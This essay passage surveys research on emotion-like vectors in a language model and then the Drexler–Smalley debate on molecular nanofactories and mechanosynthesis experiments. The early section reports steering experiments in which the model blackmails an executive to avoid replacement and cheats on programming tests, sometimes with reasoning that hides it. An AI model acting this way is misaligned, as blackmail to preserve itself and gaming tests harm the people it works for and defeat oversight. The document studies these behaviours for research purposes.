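A language model may pick up something like emotions without anyone designing them. It first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast amount of human writing. Keeping track of feelings helps with this, since an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant, and in that role it draws on what it has learned about people.

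*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the team's employer, Anthropic. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and a concept can correspond to a direction, or vector, in the space of those numbers. For each of 171 emotion words, the team had the model write 1,200 short stories, spread over 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. The stories could not use the word or a direct synonym. The team averaged the model's internal numbers across each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This left one vector for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm".

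The vectors responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reported taking Tylenol and being free of pain, and asked for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, made the "terrified" vector more active in the model's later layers.

To find out whether the vectors affect choices, the team wrote 64 activities and asked the model which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. An activity's score correlated positively with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively with how strongly it activated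 the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

A correlation like this doesn't show whether the vector causes the preference. To test that, the team used a technique called steering, adding vectors to the model's internal numbers while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the rating scale used in chess, a gain of 212 points would turn an even contest into one that the activity wins about 77 percent of the time. Across the 35 vectors the team tried, those that correlated with higher scores in the first test also tended to raise scores when added.

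Stated preferences are cheap, so the tests of behavior are more telling. In one, the model played an assistant at a company and learned from emails that another system would soon replace it. It also learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 here, because the final version too often recognized the situation as a test. In another, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers faster than any honest method could. It could cheat with a shortcut that worked on the test lists but would fail on others. Small amounts of steering changed the results greatly:

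| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

On seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time with strong steering toward it. Its written reasoning sometimes showed no sign of desperation even when steering had made it cheat.

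The result for nervousness comes closest to Damasio's idea of a warning signal. When the team suppressed the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. Strong anger disrupted the model's planning, and it told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. This resembles Simon's remark that an emotional trigger can become disruptive. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the vectors do more than mark things as good or bad.

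These states differ greatly from human moods in that the vectors are mostly local and track the emotion relevant to the text at hand. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the team found no lasting state of that kind in the model. They searched for one with a separate method, but the results were too messy to trust. However, the model can draw on earlier text, so it may recreate an emotion whenever it becomes relevant. It also uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in stories.

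Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions because they influence behavior much as emotions do in people. They stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything. The results also do not show that a model needs such states to reason, because the team strengthened and weakened individual vectors but did not remove them all to see whether the model's judgment got worse. A model trained on human writing might have emotion-like states simply because people have emotions, in which case a machine built differently could reason without them.

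### Giving models the psychologists' tests

Models do well on tests of emotional intelligence. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave five such tests to six models, ten times each. In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

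The models might have seen some of the published questions in training, but they also averaged 86 percent, compared with 56 percent for people, on a test whose copyrighted questions do not appear in the article. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of all five tests, which people found about as hard overall as the originals. People judged only 12 percent of the new scenarios to be highly similar to an old one.

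This shows that a system can know a lot about emotions without having a human body, and probably without feeling them. But it has little bearing on Damasio's theory, because his patients still had their knowledge and had trouble using it. A machine with the same trouble would probably score high on a written test.

The Iowa Gambling Task is more relevant, since players have to act on what they learn from the cards. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave it to 120 people and five 2024 and 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs in case the models had memorized the game. All five models chose the good decks significantly more often than people did, and four came close to two well-known, nearly optimal strategies. One usually takes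 the deck with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. The other gives extra credit to decks it has tried less often.

These simple strategies are perhaps stronger evidence than the language models. Each is a few lines of code that keep a running tally for every deck, and hardly anyone would say a tally has emotions. The game is hard for people partly because they can't keep exact tallies in their heads. It may well reveal how they cope with that limit, but it can't show that playing well requires emotion.

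Li and colleagues also found that the models played differently from people. The models relied more on accumulated results and stuck more consistently to the deck that seemed best. All but one also reacted more strongly to losses. In a second game, players bet on which color of box hid a coin. People bet little when the odds were close and much more when one color was clearly likelier, but the models changed their bets much less. Two of them staked about 90 percent at any odds. Those two earned the highest scores in that game, but good judgment includes knowing how much to risk, and it would be reckless to handle one's savings that way.

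Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, tried to build a somatic marker into a small language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. He recorded the emotion-related part of the model's internal activity while it processed an experience, then added some of that activity back as an "echo" when a similar situation came up. The model made good choices 52 percent of the time with only a written description of the earlier experience, 80 percent with both the description and the echo, and 22 percent with the echo alone. The result for the echo alone was not significantly different from the result with no memory at all.

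Glover compares the model that had only the description to Damasio's patients. The comparison is suggestive, and the result supports the idea that an emotion-like signal can help turn knowledge into action. But the patients had lost something, whereas Glover added something to an intact model. The larger models that Li and colleagues tested did well at the gambling task without an echo, so the echo may have made up for the weakness of a very small model.

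### Whether the machine stays in bed

Marsh predicted that a machine without feelings would solve problems but stay passive when faced with any choice. The models in the Anthropic study were not passive. In one programming session, Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens (fragments of text) of its budget, decided to be efficient, and carried on with the remaining tasks. On the impossible programming tasks, it tried one approach after another. In the blackmail tests, it sometimes threatened an executive without being told to.

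Marsh's argument fails as an obstacle to general AI whether or not Claude has feelings. Someone could defend her claim that decisions need feelings by supposing that Claude has them, but then engineers would already have built a machine that feels. If Claude feels nothing, then a machine can act without feeling.

A better objection is that Claude's goals came from people. Its developers trained it to be helpful, a user typed a request, and it might have done nothing otherwise. But a machine could be extremely capable while pursuing goals that people chose for it. To show that this limits its ability, a critic would have to explain why a machine reasons worse when its goals come from people.

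### A body that has to keep itself going

Damasio later offered an explanation in his 2018 book *The Strange Order of Things*, which traced feelings to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a living body's temperature, chemistry and energy within the limits it can survive. On this view, a feeling is how the body's state shows up in the mind, and things matter to an animal because it can die.

In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio applied the idea to robots in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They argued that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have a goal of its own, to preserve itself. They proposed robots with soft bodies and many kinds of sensors, organized around a process like homeostasis. They expected such robots to have an equivalent of feeling and to function better across a range of environments.

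This proposes building feeling machines, so it is hardly an argument that they are impossible. It also combines a claim about ability with a claim about consciousness. The claim about ability is that a machine that has to look after itself will cope better with changing surroundings. Engineers could test this by comparing robots that regulate their own condition with similar robots that don't. The claim is plausible for a robot that works alone for months, and less so for a program that proves theorems.

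The gambling scores and the steering experiments don't count against the claim about consciousness, that real feeling requires a vulnerable body, because they measure only what a system does. Even if the claim is true, it limits what machines can do only if feeling contributes something that regulation without feeling can't. Simon's hunger threshold regulates a need without any feeling, and nobody has yet identified a task that requires feeling as well as regulation.

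Sloman thought bodies matter for only some kinds of mind. In his 1990 post he accepted that a machine would need a physiology, or a simulation of one, to have the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled. But he thought a nearly bodiless intelligence with the right design could be excited about a coming mathematical discovery and sorry when it failed. He gave no evidence for this, and Damasio would presumably deny it.

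Claude's token budget is a borderline case. As the model noted how much it had used, its "desperate" vector became more active and its "happy" vector less active. This resembles Simon's interrupts, some of which respond to the body's supplies running low. But a model is not damaged when it runs out of tokens, so the budget is not the kind of stake Damasio has in mind.

### Copying a person or doing a person's work

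Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can model the brain applies to the body too, because they treat mind and body as a single system. If emotion depends on the brain, hormones, gut and nerves acting on one another, writing equations for emotion would mean writing them for much of the body.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport replied that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, and that they had not ruled out other kinds of theory. He added that a perfect model of the human system may be unnecessary, and perhaps unhelpful.

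His last point seems the most important, and the examples above support it. Simon's interrupt does not model the nervous system, a value function for chess does not model a player's body, and Anthropic did not have to model hormones for Claude to end up with states that push it toward caution or recklessness. The body's complexity is a serious obstacle to copying a particular person's emotions exactly, but much less of one to building something that ranks options, directs attention and prompts action.

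Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that such substitutes will fail in situations unlike those in the training data. Sutskever has a similar complaint about generalization, but he thinks people learn by some principle that engineers could also use, while Landgrebe and Smith think the weakness comes from a permanent limit on what mathematics can capture. Sutskever allowed that the job might be harder if human neurons do more computing than most researchers assume. If machines got better at unfamiliar problems after no more practice than a person needs, that would favor Sutskever's view, and researchers could test this without knowing whether the machines feel anything.

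## The proposal for molecular manufacturing and the three views of it

The dispute over molecular manufacturing concerns a design that Drexler worked out between 1981 and 1992. He took its general aim from a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in December 1959 and published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960).

### From tiny lathes to protein machines

Feynman wanted to use machines to build smaller machines. An operator would work a set of levers, and mechanical hands a quarter of the usual size would copy every movement. Those hands would make a quarter-size lathe and a set of hands a quarter of their own size. The operator would have to improve the precision of the tools at every stage, or the smallest hands would shake too much to be useful. Each set of hands could make ten more. Materials would cost almost nothing, because a billion lathes at 1/4000 scale contain less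 than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe (10⁹/4000³ ≈ 0.016).

Feynman thought people might eventually arrange individual atoms as they liked, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. He saw nothing in the principles of physics to prevent it. But he warned that machines don't simply scale down. For example, small parts would cling together, and a tiny gasoline engine would lose heat too fast for the fuel to explode.

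Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, proposed starting with molecules instead. Cells already make parts to atomic specifications, so engineers could design new proteins, get bacteria to produce them, and let the parts assemble themselves in water, as the parts of a ribosome do. He listed natural counterparts for motors, cables, bearings, pumps and clamps.

Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler replied that an engineer only needs some proteins that fold predictably. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, that would still leave 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. He was right about this, and in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) he reported that designing and making a new protein took only weeks.

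Drexler's next step is more controversial. Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, so he wanted them to build a second generation of machines from compact parts with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These could work in a vacuum, or in extreme heat or cold. He argued that a critic would have to deny that people can design proteins, that proteins can form complex machines, or that protein machines can build the second generation. The first two claims are now very hard to deny. But his list leaves out the possibility that someone might build the second generation and find that it works badly.

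### The free assembler and the factory

*Engines of Creation* (1986) made molecular manufacturing famous through the replicating assembler, a machine that could build many things, including more assemblers. In the description that Freitas and Merkle quote, the assembler looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape for moving the arm and changing its tools, and conveyors bring energy and groups of atoms to the assembler.

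Drexler soon dropped this approach to manufacturing. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis, he described a nanofactory, a desktop factory with many molecular machines fixed in place. He later called the earlier approach "needlessly complex and inefficient". A free assembler would have to do every job needed to copy itself, whereas a machine in a factory can repeat one job while conveyors supply it and computers direct it.

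Some well-known objections apply only to the free assembler. In the letters that Baum introduced, Smalley asked how a nanobot would choose the right tool, notice that it was damaged, and correct its errors. Drexler answered that a factory would use computers, conveyors and spare machinery for this. Jones observed in Physics World that a nanoscale submarine in the bloodstream would probably stick to the first surface it met, but a desktop factory would not have to move through fluid.

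The proposal still included self-copying, though. Freitas and Merkle point out that no single machine in the factory could copy itself, but a factory able to make all its own components could make a second factory in about an hour. *Nanosystems* also kept a very small assembler as a possible stage on the way to the factory. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and be about 100 nanometers across. Objections to small assemblers therefore still matter for one route to a factory.

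### How the factory would make something

The system in the 1992 design would weigh about a kilogram and make a product of the same weight, about 20 centimeters across, in roughly an hour. Its raw material would be a solution of small organic molecules. *What is a Nanofactory?*, on a website about molecular assemblers, suggests simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or propane for a factory that makes products from diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded material resembling diamond.

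The factory first has to sort these molecules. In *Nanosystems*, wheels in the factory wall have pockets shaped to bind one kind of molecule. As a wheel turns, a pocket picks up a molecule from the liquid and carries it inside, where a rod pushes it out. A series of such wheels removes more impurities than a single wheel. Other machines then attach the molecule to a tool and convert it into a form that reacts readily. Drexler compared a tool to a stapler that holds a single staple. The tool carries a few atoms and attaches them to the workpiece, the unfinished product, by a chemical reaction.

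Making or breaking chosen bonds by positioning molecules in this way is called mechanosynthesis. One of Drexler's examples, illustrated alongside the 2003 letters, adds a single carbon atom to a workpiece. The atom starts joined to the tool by a double bond, which consists of two bonds of different kinds. The machine presses the atom against a reactive spot on the workpiece, where it forms new bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks the weaker bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other and leaves the carbon on the workpiece.

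Mills and robot arms would do this work. In a mill, belts and rollers would press a stream of tools against a stream of workpieces in the same way every time, so each mill would make large numbers of one kind of block. A robot arm could put different pieces in different places. Drexler designed the arm to be thick and stubby because heat bends a floppy arm further than a stiff one. Used tools would travel down a tube in the middle of the arm, and new ones would come up.

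The mills would make blocks up to about a micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) wide, and progressively larger arms would join these into larger pieces. The system would have ten stages. Drexler illustrated the principle with a car that robots build from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have built from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. A thousand cubes stack into a cube ten times as wide, so ten stages multiply the width by 10¹⁰, enough to go from a molecule 0.3 nanometers across to an object three meters across.

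### Why small machines would be fast

A single molecular arm would take more than a billion years to build a gram of product, even at a million atoms a second, as Chris Phoenix, another advocate of nanofactories, noted in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003). The factory therefore needs an enormous number of arms or mills. Drexler argues that a small mass of them would be enough for high output.

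His argument starts from the fact that a part moving at speed v takes a time L/v to travel a distance L. At one meter a second, an arm that sweeps through one meter makes one movement a second, while an arm a millionth of the size sweeps through one micron and makes a million. Feynman had already given a reason why the speed need not fall as the machine shrinks. If a flywheel shrinks and spins faster in the same proportion, its rim speed and the stress in the material stay the same.

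Output for each kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. A machine that handles a thousandth of its own weight in each cycle handles its full weight in 1,000 cycles, whatever its size. This takes about 17 minutes at one cycle a second and a thousandth of a second at a million cycles a second. The larger machines in the factory would cycle more slowly, but they would have far fewer pieces to join.

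By these figures, a kilogram an hour is a fairly modest rate. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts Drexler's arm at 4 million atoms. If it added one atom at a time, a million times a second, it would handle its own weight in four seconds and 900 times its weight in an hour. About 10¹⁶ arms, weighing 1.1 grams in total, could therefore place all the atoms in a kilogram of carbon in an hour.

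The scaling argument is sound mechanics, but it only shows how fast parts could move if nothing impeded them. It doesn't show that they would slide freely, that each reaction would finish in time, or that the factory would stay cool. Drexler did have an example of fast chemistry, since some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second.

### Smalley: the chemistry would not work

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, and he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. His best-known objection was that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to handle atoms, but he also made a broader argument about chemistry. In a reaction, many atoms have to shift together along a particular path. An enzyme surrounds the molecules with a large, carefully arranged group of atoms that guides them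 along it. Smalley concluded that an assembler would need something very like an enzyme at the end of its arm.

Smalley thought Drexler's tool would have the same limits as living cells if it worked in water, and would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries" if it worked without water.

Drexler replied that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by reactions in solution or from vapor, and that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could do much of what a solvent does. This is a good answer to the idea that precise construction needs wholly unknown chemistry. But in those processes, vast numbers of molecules meet at random, so their success does not show that a machine could carry out the same reactions one at a time at chosen sites.

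Smalley also worried about public fear. He had recently read 30 essays by school students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." This worry may help explain why he kept returning to nanobots when Drexler was defending a factory.

### Jones and Whitesides: soft machines would work better

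Jones thought molecular machines were possible but objected to making them stiff. In water, drag overwhelms a nanoscale object's momentum, the surrounding molecules batter it constantly, and any surface it touches attracts it strongly. In a cell, random motion carries molecules to their destinations, mutual attraction holds matching parts together, and flexible proteins do work by changing shape. Jones thought engineers should use the same methods, either with parts borrowed from cells or with synthetic imitations of them.

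He could point to working examples. Carlo Montemagno, Harold Craighead and their colleagues had taken a rotary motor from living cells, mounted it on a nickel post 200 nanometers high, and attached a propeller about a micron long. When they added ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel, the propeller turned. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 2001. He doubted that assemblers were workable and thought biology offered better models for nanoscale machines.

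Jones also believed that evolution had brought life close to the best possible design for the nanoscale, and said he would be "very surprised" if people could do better. Drexler had anticipated this argument in 1981 by pointing out that evolution has left bone weaker than graphite composite and nerves slower than wires. Drexler's argument seems stronger, because even if cells are superbly adapted to warm water, they may not be a guide to the best machine for a dry vacuum.

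A vacuum would eliminate drag and collisions with water molecules, but Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, notes that the parts would still vibrate with heat and their surfaces would still attract each other. He also lists other challenges, including designing a workable motor and keeping stray molecules out. In a later interview quoted by the Foresight Institute, he described himself as both a fan and a critic of Drexler, and said that scaling down mechanical engineering would be "very much more difficult" than many of Drexler's followers think.

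### Drexler, Freitas and Merkle: the rest is engineering

Drexler, Freitas and Merkle think established physics supports the claim that the factory could work. The first half of *Nanosystems* estimates how far heat would move a part, how often errors would occur, and how much energy would turn into heat. Drexler then uses these results to design bearings, gears, motors and a whole factory. Stiff parts would keep thermal movement small. In a sealed vacuum, a reactive molecule would touch only what the machine pressed it against, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Drexler compared this work to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik.

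Proponents of molecular manufacturing disagree about where to start. Jones reports that Freitas wants to build stiff structures directly with scanning probe microscopes, which image and move single atoms with a very sharp tip. Drexler prefers to begin in water. In a conversation summarized by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization, he described self-assembling molecular "3D printers" that would build more capable devices and eventually lead to dry factories. His first steps are close to what Jones recommends, although Jones could not see how to get from soft machines to hard ones.

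The remaining work is less routine than the word "engineering" suggests, because engineers usually start with tested parts. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the calculations in *Nanosystems*. It concluded, in words Drexler quotes with approval, that things like speed and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Rintamaki, a student who hopes to see the technology built, found the mathematics good enough to be interesting, even if the machines turned out slower or weaker than the book suggests. He found only a handful of relevant experiments.

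The three views differ on four questions that experiments and better calculations can address: whether a machine can place a molecule and let go of it, whether the parts would stick together or shake out of position, whether the factory could get rid of its heat, and whether anyone could assemble such machines in useful numbers. Smalley's case depends mostly on the first question, and Jones's mostly on the other three.

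## Whether a machine can place a molecule and let go of it

Smalley's objections about fat and sticky fingers concern the last nanometer of an assembler's work, when the arm has to attach its load at one spot on the workpiece and withdraw. He published them in Scientific American in September 2001, in a short article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. In the subtitle he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear, and answered "never". Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied the main passages to a mailing list when the issue arrived.

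### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley pictured a robot arm that picks up atoms and adds perhaps a billion of them a second to a growing structure. He argued that the electrons holding two atoms together respond to the position and type of every atom close by, so pushing a new atom into place disturbs its neighbors, and the robot would have to control those too. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that five to 15 atoms move together in an ordinary reaction. He assumed that each would need its own arm. But the whole region is only about a nanometer across, and the arms are made of atoms too, so they would not fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem.

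The geometry is right. A cube of diamond one nanometer wide contains about 176 atoms. Fifteen fingers packed into that space could have only about a dozen atoms each, with no room left for the atoms they were supposed to hold.

The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atoms of the arm will bond to the atom they carry. Smalley thought it would therefore "often be impossible" to release the atom in the right place. He called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-copying mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world".

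That conclusion is stronger than the argument for it. Even if release often fails, it may work in some cases, and a designer can choose those cases. Freitas and Merkle made much the same point in 2004, adding that the ribosome already places amino acids and lets go of them. Their reply about fat fingers was weaker. They said many reactions involve only two reactants, one fixed to a surface and the other to a tip, but Smalley was counting atoms, and a single reactant can contain dozens. The main flaw in his argument was the assumption that something must hold every atom that moves in a reaction.

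### The letters of 2003

In an open letter to Smalley in April 2003, Drexler denied that his assemblers had or needed such fingers. His designs position reactive molecules and never grip loose atoms. In his carbon-placing tool, for example, the carbon atom stays bonded to the tool until it bonds to the workpiece, and no separate finger holds it. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and quoted Smalley's remark that scientists who say something is impossible are "probably wrong".

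Baum printed this letter that December with three more. In the first of these, Smalley said he was glad that he and Drexler agreed about the fingers, and argued that larger building blocks would be no easier to place, since they have more atoms to keep in order. Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes, and Smalley accepted that a machine equipped with enzymes could do precise chemistry, but only within the limits that water imposes. In 2001 he had argued that no machine could control a reaction closely enough, but now he argued that the only known tools that can do so need water to work.

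Drexler answered with what he called machine-phase chemistry. In a liquid, molecules meet at random, in every orientation, so chemists rely on some parts of a molecule being more reactive than others. In a nanofactory, the machinery would keep unwanted reactants apart and hold the right ones in position while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. Drexler expected about a million operations a second, which would give the molecules about a million chances to react in each operation. The machine would not need a finger to hold each atom because the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbors. If some combination gave the wrong product, the designer could change the tool or the conditions, or choose a different product to make.

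In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love, and that an arm that moves in only a few directions can't guide all the atoms in a reaction. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The fat fingers argument failed because it applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed. The claim about water was wrong. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* later pointed out that Zaks and Klibanov had reported in 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water, and some can act on vapors with no liquid. Precise chemistry therefore doesn't always need water, although no enzyme is known to build diamond.

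The letters could not settle how short the list of workable reactions was. Merkle and a colleague had calculated that Drexler's carbon-placing reaction could proceed without an energy barrier. That was useful support for one reaction, but only experiments could show how many others would work or how often any of them would go wrong.

### Which bond breaks

The sticking problem is easier to judge as a question about bonds. Once the load has attached to the workpiece, there is a chain that runs from the tool to the load, then to an atom on the surface, then to the atoms beneath. As the tool pulls back it stretches the whole chain, and the result depends on which link gives way:

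- If the tool separates from the load, it has made its delivery.
- If the load separates from the surface, the tool leaves with its load.
- If the surface atom separates from the atoms beneath it, the tool carries off a piece of the workpiece.

A tool that adds material must hold its load strongly enough to carry it, but more weakly than the workpiece will. Chemists can adjust how strongly the tool holds by making it from different atoms.

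Heat makes the outcome less certain. Other things being equal, the chance that the wrong bond breaks falls roughly as e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the difference in energy between the two bonds. To keep mistakes to one in a million at room temperature, the difference has to be about 14 times kT, or 0.36 electronvolts. That is modest, since strong bonds differ from one another by more. But bond energies are only a rough guide, because the outcome also depends on the angle of the pull and on whether several bonds break together or one after another.

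### Moving atoms before 2025

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM dragged 35 xenon atoms across a cold nickel surface to spell the company's name. They used a scanning tunneling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap. This current drops steeply as the gap widens, so the microscope can trace the surface's bumps and hollows. Xenon barely bonds to anything, so the atoms were easy to move and release.

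In 1999, Wilson Ho and H. J. Lee picked up a carbon monoxide molecule with the tip and chemically bonded it to a chosen iron atom. Freitas and Merkle cited this experiment against the fat fingers argument because it needed only one tip. However, Ho and Lee also used a voltage to help transfer the molecule.

In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues moved single atoms without using a voltage. They pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current, against a silicon surface and pulled out a selected atom. They could also put an atom back into the hole. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues pressed a tip against a surface to make the two swap atoms, and used this method to write the letters "Si" in silicon atoms among tin atoms at room temperature.

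These experiments showed that a machine could place a strongly bonded atom and let go of it, at least sometimes. Their main weakness was the tip, which experimenters often prepare by touching it to the surface. This rearranges the atoms at its end in ways they can't easily check, so a reaction that works with one tip may fail with the next. In a laboratory, someone can keep trying until they get a good tip, but a method this unreliable would be useless in a factory.

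### Moriarty's objection

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with such microscopes, made a more detailed case than Smalley's. He criticized Freitas's scheme for building diamond in a letter, then debated mechanosynthesis with Phoenix in 56 pages of correspondence. Much of the debate was about the constraints that surface physics imposes, according to Soft Machines, the blog where Jones published it.

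An atom at a bare surface has spare bonds with nothing to attach to. It tends to pair up with a neighbor or shift to a new position, so a half-built object may not keep the shape the machine gave it. A coat of hydrogen can prevent this by occupying the spare bonds, but then the machine has to remove hydrogen before each step and perhaps replace it afterwards.

In *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, published on Soft Machines, Jones complained that Drexler's supporters tend to say "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". He argued that each failure takes them further from a machine that can build anything chemistry allows. He still praised Freitas and Merkle for making proposals specific enough to criticize.

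Moriarty objected mainly to the breadth of the proposal. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, described the goal as a nanofactory that would make large products "of virtually any design/type". IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Drexler had made a "careful and clever choice" of chemical system in *Nanosystems*. But Moriarty could never see why people claimed that the same schemes would extend to practically every element. He also thought Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the proposal.

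In a conversation summarized by Open Philanthropy (2014), Moriarty said that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials. Speaking optimistically, he thought that in about 30 years researchers might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom, though by a method that could not be scaled up.

This seems to be the most defensible skeptical position, because success with silicon is little evidence of success with steel. But it is less damaging to Drexler's case than it may sound, because a factory that could build only with stiff carbon would still be remarkable. Such a factory would need a small set of reactions that work almost every time.

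### A microscope turned upside down

CBN Nano Technologies dealt with the unreliable tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The moving part is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimeters high. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans and blunts its top, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometers across, with its atoms in regular rows. This terrace is the workpiece, and tall, identical molecules scattered across the facing surface serve as the sharp tips. When the terrace sweeps over one of them, current flows through the molecule's narrow end and produces an image of the terrace.

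Chemists make the molecules in flasks by ordinary methods, so the team knows which atoms are at the working end. Each molecule has a rigid cage like the smallest unit of diamond, except that one corner is a germanium atom instead of carbon. Three legs attach the cage to the silicon below. On top of the germanium are two carbon atoms in a line, capped by an iodine atom that keeps them from reacting too early. Raising the voltage knocks off the iodine and exposes a highly reactive carbon. Some molecules land the wrong way up, but they usually give fainter images, and the operators can avoid them.

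Barrera and colleagues first used these tools to remove single hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated terrace. They lined up a tool with the chosen atom and set the voltage to zero, so that no current could drive the reaction. Then they moved the terrace 0.2 nanometers closer, drew it back and took another image. If nothing had changed, they tried again, moving it 0.05 nanometers closer each time. In the example they describe, the hydrogen came away when the terrace had moved 0.35 nanometers. They removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

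Their calculations indicate why simple motion is enough. When the tool is further away, the hydrogen faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. This is about 3,000 times the thermal energy (kT) at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin, so heat would never carry the hydrogen across. As the gap closes, the barrier disappears, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon because this lowers its energy by about 2 electronvolts.

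Smalley argued in 2001 that atoms move in whatever way lowers the energy of their surroundings, and he gave this as a reason a robot could not control them. Here the same tendency helps the robot. The operators control only the position of the terrace, and the atoms move to the intended result on their own because it has lower energy.

### Leaving carbon behind

Cowie and colleagues then used the same molecule to add material. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the coated terrace with voltage pulses, leaving two bare silicon atoms, one on each side of a trough between rows. Next they took the iodine off a tool, well away from the building site so that the iodine wouldn't land there. They centered the tool under the two bare atoms, set the voltage to zero and moved the terrace closer in small steps until the image changed. Finally, they used a fresh molecule to inspect the result.

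In the team's simulation, the tool's end carbon bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms. When the terrace pulls away, the carbon-germanium bond breaks. The two carbon atoms briefly stand upright on the terrace, then tip across the trough and bond to the other bare silicon atom. The pull is straight, without the 90-degree twist that Drexler's carbon tool would need.

The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. Placed pairs stayed intact for days to weeks. The researchers could also add a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported on silicon before. Their longest sequence of these additions took four transfers and produced two chains side by side.

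| Structure after each transfer | Successes | Success rate | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 93% |
| Two pairs side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91% |
| A four-carbon chain beside a pair | 45 of 49 | 92% | 83% |
| Two four-carbon chains | 27 of 32 | 84% | 70% |

The last column is the product of the success rates, calculated as if the steps don't affect each other's chances. On that assumption, about 70 percent of attempts to build the eight-carbon structure would succeed without a mistake. The rate for the final step is the least certain because it comes from only 32 trials. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 68 to 93 percent.

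Across the four steps, the tool left its load in the intended arrangement in 327 of 351 attempts. This answers the sticky fingers objection for one kind of load on one kind of surface. In nine attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from beside the site instead of leaving its carbon, which is the sort of failure Smalley worried about, where a neighboring atom takes part in the reaction.

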